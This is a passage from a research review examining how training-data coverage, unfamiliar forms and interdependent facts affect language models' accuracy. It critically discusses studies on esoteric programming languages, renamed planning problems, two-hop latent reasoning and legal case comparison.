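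Rare combinations of facts seem to be a separate problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about invented people. The models could correctly answer who a person's closest friend was and when that friend was born, but they failed when a question required both steps without written reasoning, even when they got 97% of single facts right. Adding text that combined facts helped with new questions about the people in that text, but never with questions about anyone else. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that a mixture of plain facts and worked examples beat either alone on questions with two to four steps. Counting how often a domain's facts appear could therefore overestimate how well a model can reason with them.

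#### Does frequency cause the difference?

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, went beyond correlation by changing the training data. They asked the model questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but the OLMo 2 corpus mentions France about three times as often. At intervals during training, they tested whether the model's choice was best predicted by how often the training text had mentioned each country, which country came first in the question, or the true areas.

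Small models trained from scratch to compare countries by area first favoured the country mentioned more often in their training data, then favoured a particular position in the question, and finally compared the areas. They reached the last stage only if examples of the task made up at least 0.1% of the training data. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference for famous countries weakened. Models learned to compare areas correctly earliest when the task examples were balanced too. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, so frequency may not be the only cause.

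The larger OLMo 2 models went through the same stages in ordinary pretraining. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion model learned to after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion tokens.

A model can appear to know which country is larger when it is only choosing the one mentioned more often. This often gives the right answer because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation between log size and log mentions is 0.62). Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. A domain test could miss this weakness if the more frequently mentioned answer is right in most of its questions.

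Model size matters because common and rare material compete for a model's limited capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model in which a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains. In this setup, a model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and that the features within each task have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's utility is its weight multiplied by its task's share of the data, the top features of the common task have utilities of 0.85, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.05, and those of the rare task have 0.15 and 0.04. A model that learns the most useful features first needs room for three features to learn one from the rare task, and room for six to learn two. Limited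 room therefore most affects rare tasks that depend on many features. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, so low coverage in a domain may harm a large model less than a small one trained on the same data.

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to keep the questions fixed and change the corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size (3.36 billion parameters) trained on 60 billion tokens from different collections of web text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 74%, the one trained on DCLM 70% and the one trained on C4 61%. FineWeb-Edu's wording was also the closest to the test's, followed by DCLM's and then C4's. But DCLM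 and C4 resembled the test almost equally despite the nine-point difference in scores, so something else must matter as well, perhaps how the pages were chosen. FineWeb-Edu, for example, consists of pages selected for their educational value.

### Can scores reveal what was in the training data?

Researchers sometimes infer a closed model's pretraining coverage from its scores. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots 500 everyday calculations in October 2025. DeepSeek V3.2 got 74% right in mathematics and unit conversion but 10.5% in biology and chemistry. They take such differences as support for the view that models "inherit a strong directional bias from their pretraining objectives", and suggest that training focused on a domain makes a model stronger there but less flexible.

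The difference is real, at nearly 12 standard errors, but the explanation is circular because Herambourg and colleagues had no independent measure of what DeepSeek had trained on. If DeepSeek had done well in biology and badly in mathematics, the same argument would have implied that its training data was rich in biology, so no pattern of scores could have counted against the explanation.

Their discussion section also mistakenly describes DeepSeek as failing almost completely in health and sports. Their own table gives it 48% there, slightly more than ChatGPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

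The scoring suggests other explanations. Rounding problems and arithmetic slips made up about two thirds of all errors, and an answer had to match the display of an online calculator exactly. Gemini lost credit for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. One biology question asked for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy, and DeepSeek was marked wrong because it used a different rule of thumb from the calculator's. Four of the study's seven authors work for the company that makes the calculators.

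Hu and colleagues guess that Chinese-language data helps Qwen in consumer fields, but this guess has the same weakness. To test it, they would need at least an estimate of how much Chinese text about shopping and travel Qwen and its rivals were each trained on.

### Other advantages of common domains

Even with a good count of the training data, coverage is hard to separate from the other advantages of a common domain. Code, for example, is plentiful, but it is also easy to score automatically and comes with manuals and worked solutions. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) argues that current models do best on problems that experts have already defined, with digitised data and solutions that someone can clearly prove or disprove. Domains with these features are likely to have more training text too, so coverage would predict success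 even if checkability were the real cause.

Ye and colleagues' results show how much later training can matter. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared the same pretraining data. The version trained after pretraining only on examples of good answers solved 18% of the unseen GSM8K problems on a single try, while the version that also had reinforcement learning solved 74%. Coverage in pretraining can't explain that difference. At 32 billion parameters, the gap shrank to 12 percentage points.

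The amount of text is a crude measure of how rich the data is. *Everything in Moderation* (2026), a study of mid-training, defines coverage as a domain's share of the training tokens, but warns that this doesn't directly measure quality, difficulty or the number of distinct examples. A million near-identical invoices, for example, would add many tokens but little variety. Raising one domain's share also lowers the share of the others, so an experimenter can't change one share alone.

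*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that forecasting models did slightly better on a kind of data that their training corpus contained, but it treats this as an association, not a proven cause. Settling whether coverage is the cause would take a benchmark that sorts its questions by whether each model's corpus covered them, applied to several models with different corpora. Every model would face the same questions, so a domain that was simply hard would be hard for all of them. If coverage is the cause, a model trained on plenty of tax law and little chemistry should do better in tax law, relative to chemistry, than a model trained on the reverse. This test would require developers to disclose what was in each corpus, and most don't.

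## What happens when the same problem is put in an unfamiliar form?

Models usually solve far fewer problems when researchers restate the same problems in a rare programming language or with meaningless names. The best agents can recover nearly all of the loss with tools that let them work in a familiar language first. Both results suggest that familiarity helps make reasoning reliable, though the rare languages in these tests are also hard to write in.

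The test compares a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem. If only the form has changed and accuracy falls, the unfamiliar form must be the cause, not the difficulty of the problem itself. Researchers also don't need to search a secret training corpus, which is the main obstacle to correlating accuracy with training frequency.

That condition is hard to meet. The right answer must stay the same, the prompt must explain the new form fully, and the new form must be no harder to use for someone who knows both forms equally well. Renaming the pieces in a chess problem meets all three requirements. Posing a long division problem in Roman numerals fails the third, because Roman numerals make division harder even for someone who has used them all their life.

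In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models counterfactual variants of familiar tasks, each with one of the usual rules changed. One variant was addition in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the variants but worse than on the ordinary tasks. McCoy and colleagues made a similar comparison between common and rare shift ciphers.

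### Eighty problems in five rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) poses the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as puzzles or jokes and hardly anyone uses for work. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single symbol. Befunge-98 programs are grids of commands that run in any of four directions, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions. All five esoteric languages can in principle express any program that Python can.

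In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. By this count, the five languages are about 340 to 62,000 times rarer than Python. The tags are a rough measure, since a repository about Brainfuck may contain mostly Python. In a later count of program files, there was about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files and one Shakespeare file for every 10 million.

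Here is a program that reads a line of text and prints it again, in Python and in Brainfuck:

```
Python:      print(input())
Brainfuck:   ,[.,]
```

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The first comma reads one character and stores its numeric code in the current cell. The brackets form a loop that repeats until that cell contains zero. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the second comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the second comma stores a zero and the loop ends.

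Arithmetic is much more awkward. The characters "2" and "3" have the codes 50 and 51, so a program that simply adds them gets 101, the code for the letter "e". A correct program has to turn the characters into numbers, handle minus signs and totals too large for one cell, and then print the answer digit by digit, whereas Python can do the whole task in one line.

Sharma and Chopra tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every prompt included full documentation of the language. One of the researchers had solved most of the problems using the same documentation and an interpreter to run the code. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for the problem.

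The four models with published Python and JavaScript scores solved 79 or 80 of the 80 problems in each language. In the rare languages, no model solved more than nine, and every problem solved was one of the 20 easiest. The conference abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* makes a weaker comparison, between scores of 0% to 11% in the rare languages and 85% to 95% on standard programming tests, because those tests use different problems.

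The failures were also consistent. When GPT-5.4 had eight tries at each problem and needed only one success, its average score across the five languages rose from 1.5% to 2.5%.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but by their published scores it was only 0.25, from 26 problems solved to 31 out of 2,000 across all models and languages. GPT-5.4 went from two to seven in Befunge-98, and the changes elsewhere cancelled out. The examples were easy problems from the benchmark, so a model could have scored three out of 80 by copying them, unless the researchers excluded them from the scoring. In Whitespace, every model still scored zero.

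GPT-5.4's errors differed by programming language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid code, and its most common error was a wrong answer. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs were invalid and never ran. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible text, even when the prompt forbade it.

### Agents that wrote programs to write the programs

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six coding agents, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could run code as often as they liked and reuse anything they had written for earlier problems. They had three submissions per problem and never saw the tests, only how many they had passed.

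| Problems solved | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| *Average of the six* | 84% | 48% | 48% | 35% | |
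| *GitHub repositories* | 125 | 11 | 86 | 2,028 | |

These scores changed very little when the tests were repeated. Sharma and colleagues ran three separate sessions for each agent and language, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two. It is less certain which model the weakest agent used, because the settings list the identifier for Kimi K2 Thinking, not K2.5.

Agents that perform similarly on familiar problems can perform very differently on unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 84% and 82% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, but 99.7% and 33% in the rare programming languages. A company that chose between them using ordinary programming scores would miss this difference.

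In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 solved at most five Brainfuck problems, even when it could see the expected outputs and revise each program up to five times. As an agent, it solved 79 without seeing the expected outputs, so feedback alone can't explain the improvement.

The agents' logs suggest a better explanation. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often used metaprogramming: instead of writing the code directly, they wrote a Python program that generated it. The Python program kept track of details that are easy to lose in Brainfuck. For instance, if a total was stored in cell 10 and the pointer was at cell 3, the Python program would print seven ">" symbols to move the pointer there.

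Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it wrote a 1,884-character program that failed the tests. It then built a small Python library for generating Brainfuck, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems. Nothing in the prompt had suggested this approach.

### Did the agents learn the languages or avoid them?

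Sharma and colleagues repeated the test without allowing generators. In Brainfuck, Opus solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. When the researchers allowed generators but not in Python, GPT-5.4 still solved 77 Brainfuck problems using JavaScript and 79 using Rust, and Opus solved 63 and 55. The models did much better when they could work in a familiar language, even if it wasn't Python.

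This supports the view that the agents turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. The ban may not explain the whole drop, though, because the researchers enforced it by removing the agents' command line as well. The agents could have used the command line for other things, such as running scripts that tested a program on many inputs, so some of the drop may have come from weaker testing.

The agents had also learned something about Brainfuck itself. The benchmark has only 20 easy problems, so Opus and GPT-5.4 must each have solved at least seven harder ones without a generator, whereas no model in the earlier study solved any of the harder problems. Writing a generator also requires knowing what each command does. The agents seem to have learned the rules of the language well enough to translate into it, but not to write long programs in it reliably.

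Shakespeare provides the best evidence of direct learning. Its programs are close enough to English that the strongest agents could write them without relying mainly on generators, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems. The evidence from Whitespace is less clear. Sharma and colleagues state on the project's website that the agents already solve Whitespace without a generator, but the paper's appendix describes Opus building an 84-line generator before its first Whitespace problem and using it from then on.

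For someone who needs a file in a company's private format, it may not matter whether an agent learns the format or translates into it. But translation requires a format that a program can produce and a way to check the result. The interpreter provided that check here. DELEGATE-52's basic tools included no comparable check, which may be one reason they didn't help.

#### Advice and helper code for weaker agents

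To find out what the weaker agents lacked, Sharma and colleagues gave them written advice based on Opus's successful runs. The advice was to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them on varied inputs and correct the generator instead of the Brainfuck it produced. In a separate condition, the agents also received helper code, which came mainly from Opus's work on the same benchmark but contained no solutions.

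| Problems solved out of 80 | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, but giving Sonnet the code brought it level with Opus in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mid-level agents could understand the idea but couldn't write the code to carry it out. Haiku couldn't use the code even when it was provided.

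This explanation fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Brainfuck code contained ready-made parts for a generator, such as routines for decimal arithmetic. The listed Befunge-98 code was only a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini still improved from 15 problems to 64. Perhaps the simulator was easier to use for testing, or its source code gave a more precise account of the language's rules than the documentation did. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

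### Are the languages rare or just hard?

Brainfuck is harder to program in than Python, as well as less common. It has no named variables or functions, so even an expert would take longer to write a program in it and make more mistakes. Without human scores in both languages, we can't conclude that rarity alone explains the fall in models' scores from 100% to a few percent.

The length of Brainfuck programs alone could cause many failures. A model that got each character right 99.99% of the time would have about a 9% chance of writing Opus's 24,500-character program without an error. A program written by hand would be shorter, but a generator still helps because the model has to get far fewer steps right and the computer does the repetitive part.

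The agents' scores also don't follow the order of rarity. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages in the follow-up study, yet the six agents did worst in it on average. They did better in Shakespeare, which is much rarer, and best in Whitespace. Among rare languages, a language's design seems to matter more than the exact amount of public code.

Sharma and Chopra argue that scarcity is nevertheless the main cause. They point out that leading models solve olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone doesn't normally reduce their accuracy to single figures, and that models also do well in mainstream languages less common than Python, such as Rust. Neither comparison settles the matter, because an olympiad proof is hard in a different way from keeping track of thousands of symbols, and Rust has the named variables and functions that Brainfuck lacks.

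*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which tested models on four other rare languages, gives some support to the idea that familiarity matters. According to Sharma and Chopra's summary, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in one of them, Pyth, whose syntax is close to Python's. Examples may therefore help more when they resemble something familiar from the model's training.

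Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their results don't prove causation. They suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it is in a model's training data while keeping the complexity of its syntax constant. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the amount of training data alone.

### Block stacking with meaningless names

Planning problems allow a fairer test, because researchers can rename everything in them without making the solution longer. In Blocksworld, a standard planning domain, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block c is on block a, and blocks a and b are on the table. The goal is to put a on b. The table below shows this problem with ordinary names and with invented ones.

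| | Ordinary names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | on c a; on-table a; on-table b; clear c; clear b; hand-empty | vep c a; zil a; zil b; dax c; dax b; mib |
| Goal | on a b | vep a b |
| Action 1 | unstack X Y: needs on X Y, clear X, hand-empty; gives holding X, clear Y | flim X Y: needs vep X Y, dax X, mib; gives rok X, dax Y |
| Action 2 | put-down X: needs holding X; gives on-table X, clear X, hand-empty | gorp X: needs rok X; gives zil X, dax X, mib |
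| Action 3 | pick-up X: needs on-table X, clear X, hand-empty; gives holding X | tas X: needs zil X, dax X, mib; gives rok X |
| Action 4 | stack X Y: needs holding X, clear Y; gives on X Y, clear X, hand-empty | quen X Y: needs rok X, dax Y; gives vep X Y, dax X, mib |
| Plan | unstack c a; put-down c; pick-up a; stack a b | flim c a; gorp c; tas a; quen a b |

The full rules also state which facts each action removes. For example, picking up a block means that the hand is no longer empty.

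With ordinary names, most people see at once that c has to come off a first. Meaningless names don't show this, so people would have to work backwards from the goal, "vep a b". Only "quen a b" produces it, and that action requires "rok a" and "dax b". "Dax b" is already true. "Tas a" would make "rok a" true, but it requires "dax a", which is false. "Flim c a" makes "dax a" true but removes "mib", which "tas a" also requires, so "gorp c" is needed to restore it. The result is the same four-step plan.

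In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones. A program checked every plan step by step. With ordinary names, Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, produced a valid plan for 27 of the 40 problems (67.5%). It solved 19 with half the names replaced and 16 (40%) with all of them replaced.

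Debnath and colleagues designed the experiment to separate structural complexity from the meaning of names. They measured structural complexity by the length of the shortest valid plan, which renaming can't change. A decades-old formula that ignores the facts each action removes predicts this length well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in three domains. But it assigns the same difficulty to the original and renamed versions of a problem, so it can't predict the fall in Qwen's score.

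The effect is probably real, because a drop from 27 to 16 would happen by chance about once in 100 tests if renaming had no effect. However, 40 problems are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. Qwen attempted every problem, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose conditions weren't met on the renamed versions. Some of the loss may therefore come from miscopied names instead of poor planning. The study tested only one model, which was old by October 2026.

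Meaningful names don't guarantee success either. Qwen solved almost none of the problems in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, even though the names in that domain were ordinary words.

#### Training on planning problems

A model can also learn to plan without meaningful names. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems and plans from ten domains. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid. They trained another copy on the same material, gradually replacing the names of objects, facts and actions with arbitrary symbols. On fully renamed problems, an average of 71.4% of that copy's plans were valid.

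That average is misleading because nearly all of the loss came from one domain, Maintenance, where the share of valid plans fell from 98% to zero. In the other nine domains combined, it fell only from about 81% to 79%, and in Blocksworld it rose from 90% to 100%. The invented names were new to Debnath and colleagues' model when it was tested, whereas this model had been trained on thousands of problems with arbitrary names. That training seems to have prevented most of the loss from meaningless names in nine of the ten domains.

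The collapse in Maintenance has at least two possible causes. Belcamino and colleagues assigned new symbols in every problem, so the same action might be "a_0" in one and "a_7" in the next. This removed both the ordinary meaning of the names and the chance to learn a symbol's meaning across problems. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects.

Changing only the layout of the plans had an equally large average effect. When Belcamino and colleagues removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the training plans, the average fell to 72.2%, and Blocksworld dropped from 90% to 4%. Part of the Blocksworld drop may be due to unstable training, since that score had also gone from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the original data.

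All versions of the model solved none of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains that were not in the training data. Their plans were mostly well formed and seldom broke the rules for individual actions, but looped or wandered without reaching the goal. Renaming caused a different kind of failure in Qwen 2.5-72B, which produced malformed and impossible actions.

Little of this small model's skill in ten domains transferred to two others. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of unfamiliar form, because a new domain changes the problem as well as the names. In Rover and Briefcase, the actions also depend on one another in new ways, and the model may have failed because it couldn't work out those dependencies.

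## Does it matter how a domain's facts depend on one another?

Models make more mistakes when an answer depends on several connected facts, even if they know each fact or can read it in the prompt. This could cause instability independently of thin training coverage. But the two causes are hard to separate even in the best-controlled experiments, because a model usually connects facts reliably only when its training included similar connections.

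### Knowing two laws but not how they interact

Suppose a 1998 law lets landlords end a tenancy with 14 days' notice, and a 2015 law requires 28 days for every home without mentioning the earlier law. In many legal systems, the later law prevails where the two conflict, so the 28-day requirement replaces the 14-day one. A model that can recite both laws but has not learned how they interact might still tell a landlord that 14 days is enough, because neither text mentions the conflict.

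Researchers isolate this kind of failure with two-hop questions, in which one fact supplies the subject of the next. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Games. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, which joins the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

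The model usually has to answer such questions without writing any reasoning, so it must find the connecting fact internally. Most professional work allows written reasoning, which makes these questions much easier. But a model writes down a connection only if it looks for one, and a landlord who asks about the 1998 law won't prompt it to look by mentioning the 2015 law.

### How often do models connect two facts they know?

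A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without connecting the two facts it depends on. Johansson is American, so many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, and a model could guess the answer from that association alone.

In November 2024, researchers published a test designed to exclude such shortcuts. They discarded questions whose first entity and answer appeared together in large public collections of training text, and questions that models could guess from part of the wording. They counted only questions for which a model knew both single facts. Without written reasoning, the best models correctly answered about 80% of questions when a country linked the two facts, but about 5% when a year did.

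Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of hops can't explain that gap. One plausible reason is that ordinary text contains far more sentences about what is true of a country than about what is true of a year. Models would then have had much more training in getting from a country to another fact.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports another case in which the structure stays the same but the success rate changes. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew from pretraining.

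Later models are much better at this. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built a new set of questions, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The last two models had meaningless filler text added after the question, and without it they scored 17% and 46%. The Gemini result is less certain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

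Missing knowledge explains almost none of these failures. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, but without written reasoning it did worse than Opus 4. How well known the facts were may still have mattered. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

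By September 2026 the limit had moved again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each on two OpenAI models. One group asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor has an airport named after them, and each version of the question identified the airport's city less directly than the last.

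| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also found Astra much stronger on tasks that require several steps in sequence without written reasoning. The 2024 percentages are therefore out of date as measures of what models can do, but they are still evidence that a model can know two facts and fail to connect them.

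### Why can a model know both facts and still fail?

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. To answer a simple question, the lower layers can look up the fact, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer that links the two facts, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. If that fact appeared only by itself in the training data, the upper layers may never have learned to look it up.

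Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small eight-layer model from scratch on meaningless symbols. The training data stated every fact individually, but only some of those facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in those examples, even when the first had not. If the second fact had not appeared in them, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

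Two changes to the model supported the explanation. Training the upper layers to look up the neglected facts helped a great deal, even though this extra training contained no two-hop examples. A looped design also helped a great deal. It sends the model's internal results through the same layers a second time, so the layers that store the second fact can use it. Subramani suspects that a looped design also explains Astra's improvement.

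Looping may not be enough, though. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested models on questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard model and a looped one both answered almost none of them. Two new designs that fed the bridge back in as if it were an input word answered nearly all, but only when training rewarded the final answer alone. When such a model was trained to predict every word, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined, though it could still recall both facts.

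Part of the difficulty is that a model seems to represent an entity differently when it is the answer than when it is a bridge between two facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 1,302 facts that the open model Qwen2.5-7B could state correctly, using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. The right entity was among the method's top ten candidates for 78% of the facts when the model stated the fact, but for at most 0.1% when the same entity served as a bridge.

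Language models learn even the simplest connections between facts late in ordinary pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time when the question required one hop. When it required two, most models were near chance, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%. Most of its advantage over the other models disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

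### What happens when one fact changes many others?

A two-hop question follows a single chain, but in many domains one change affects a whole network. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, compared three kinds of dependence in invented problems of 5 to 50 steps:

- In the grid task, the model tracks nine numbers on a 3 × 3 grid while the grid rotates, a row shifts or the corners swap.
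- In the variable task, seven variables hold different digits, and each step shifts them or calculates one from two others.
- In the network task, ten agents form alliances and rivalries. After each new one, the model has to work out every other relationship that follows from it.

Five models each attempted 40 problems at each of ten lengths, for 2,000 trials per task and 6,000 in all. Chapra and colleagues fitted the curve p^N to each model's results to estimate p, its per-step success rate. The table leaves out GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which failed nearly every problem.

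| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek | Claude's half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 9.4 steps |
| Variables | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 53 steps |
| Network | 0.863 | 0.736 | 0.684 | 4.7 steps |

In the network, one missed alliance can lead to many errors. Suppose that an ally's allies are also one's own, and that agents A, B and C form one group and D, E, F and G another. An alliance between C and D joins the groups and creates 3 × 4 = 12 alliances, so a model that records only the one between C and D misses eleven. If H then allies with A, H should gain seven allies, but a model that relies on its own record of A's allies gives H only three (A, B and C). On the grid, a wrong number can move but doesn't make other numbers wrong.

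DeepSeek made this kind of mistake in a ten-step problem. It handled the first update correctly but missed one implied alliance at the second, and that error made every later relationship it worked out wrong too. Across all five models, 1,953 of the 2,000 network attempts failed.

### Is the network task harder because of dependence or extra work?

The per-step rates are approximate. Claude's fitted rate of 0.863 predicts 48% success at 5 steps and 23% at 10, but Claude scored 35% and 5%. With 40 problems at each length, the shortfall at 5 steps could be chance, but a shortfall as large as the one at 10 steps would happen only about once in 400 tests if the fitted curve were right.

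Lucky guesses probably raised the fitted rate. Of the 25 network problems Claude got right, nine had 25 steps or more, where the curve predicts about two correct answers. In 14 of the 25 correct answers, the written steps contained a mistake. The five-step score alone implies a per-step rate of 0.81 and a half-success length of 3.3 steps. The curve also fits Claude's grid results poorly, predicting 48% at ten steps, where Claude scored 25%.

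A bigger problem is that the amount of work in a step differs between the tasks. A variable step changes at most seven digits, while a network step can affect many of the 45 pairs of agents. Suppose Claude recorded each relationship correctly 98.7% of the time, the same rate at which it completed a whole step of the variable task. It would then complete a network step with 11 relationships 0.987¹¹ ≈ 87% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Chapra and colleagues estimated. The network task may therefore be harder mainly because each step contains more small tasks. Dependence creates that extra work, but this is a different explanation from an inability to reason about networks.

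Chapra and colleagues favour the explanation that models have such an inability, and suggest that the way models process text gives them no good means of keeping the agents' relationships apart. As evidence, they report that Claude still got none of 20 problems of 15 steps right when told to restate all the relationships after every operation. But its answers grew by only 6%, from about 1,282 tokens to 1,362, so the instruction barely changed what Claude did. Labelling each agent's position raised the score from zero to four out of 20, which could be luck but may mean that the format of the problem matters.

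The models were also old by the time the study appeared in June 2026, and Chapra and colleagues tested no specialised reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1. They acknowledge that success by such models would substantially weaken their explanation. They also didn't measure how familiar the models were with each kind of problem. All the problems were invented, but updating variables resembles ordinary programming, while the training data probably contains much less that resembles working out who is whose ally ten times in a row.

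### Legal arguments with every rule supplied

Reasoning models have trouble with interdependent rules too. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) tested five of them on comparing trade secret cases. The prompts supplied the facts of both cases, the rules for comparing them and, where a task needed it, a diagram of how the facts support broader legal conclusions. A lack of legal knowledge therefore can't explain the errors.

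Suppose a company lost an earlier case partly because it had described its secret recipe at a public conference. The company in the current case didn't do this, so its lawyer can point to this distinction. The opposing lawyer can play the distinction down if the current company revealed its recipe in some other way, since both facts support the conclusion that a company failed to keep its secret. Weak support doesn't count if the same case contains strong evidence for the other side. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't play it down.

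The models had three tasks, with 253 problems in each. In one, every model listed the distinctions perfectly. In another, they judged whether a given distinction could be emphasised or played down, and accuracy ranged from 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for GPT-5. In the third, they had to find all the significant distinctions in a pair of cases, and accuracy ranged from 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 34% for the reasoning version of Qwen3.

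Some of that last drop comes from the scoring, because one wrong or missing item made the whole answer wrong. Qwen3 judged single distinctions correctly 79% of the time. With four distinctions to judge, as in the published example, it would get all of them right about 0.79⁴ ≈ 39% of the time, not far above its actual 34%. GPT-5's result is harder to explain this way. Each case had four facts and so at most eight distinctions. At 92% accuracy, GPT-5 should have judged all eight correctly about half the time, but it scored no more than 34%. Unless the final task contained harder distinctions, combining the judgments must have caused more errors.

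In one of those errors, the model gpt-oss-120b labelled a distinction significant because it had missed another fact that supported the same conclusion by a different route. To avoid this mistake, a model has to check every route through the diagram, whereas answering a two-hop question requires following only one.

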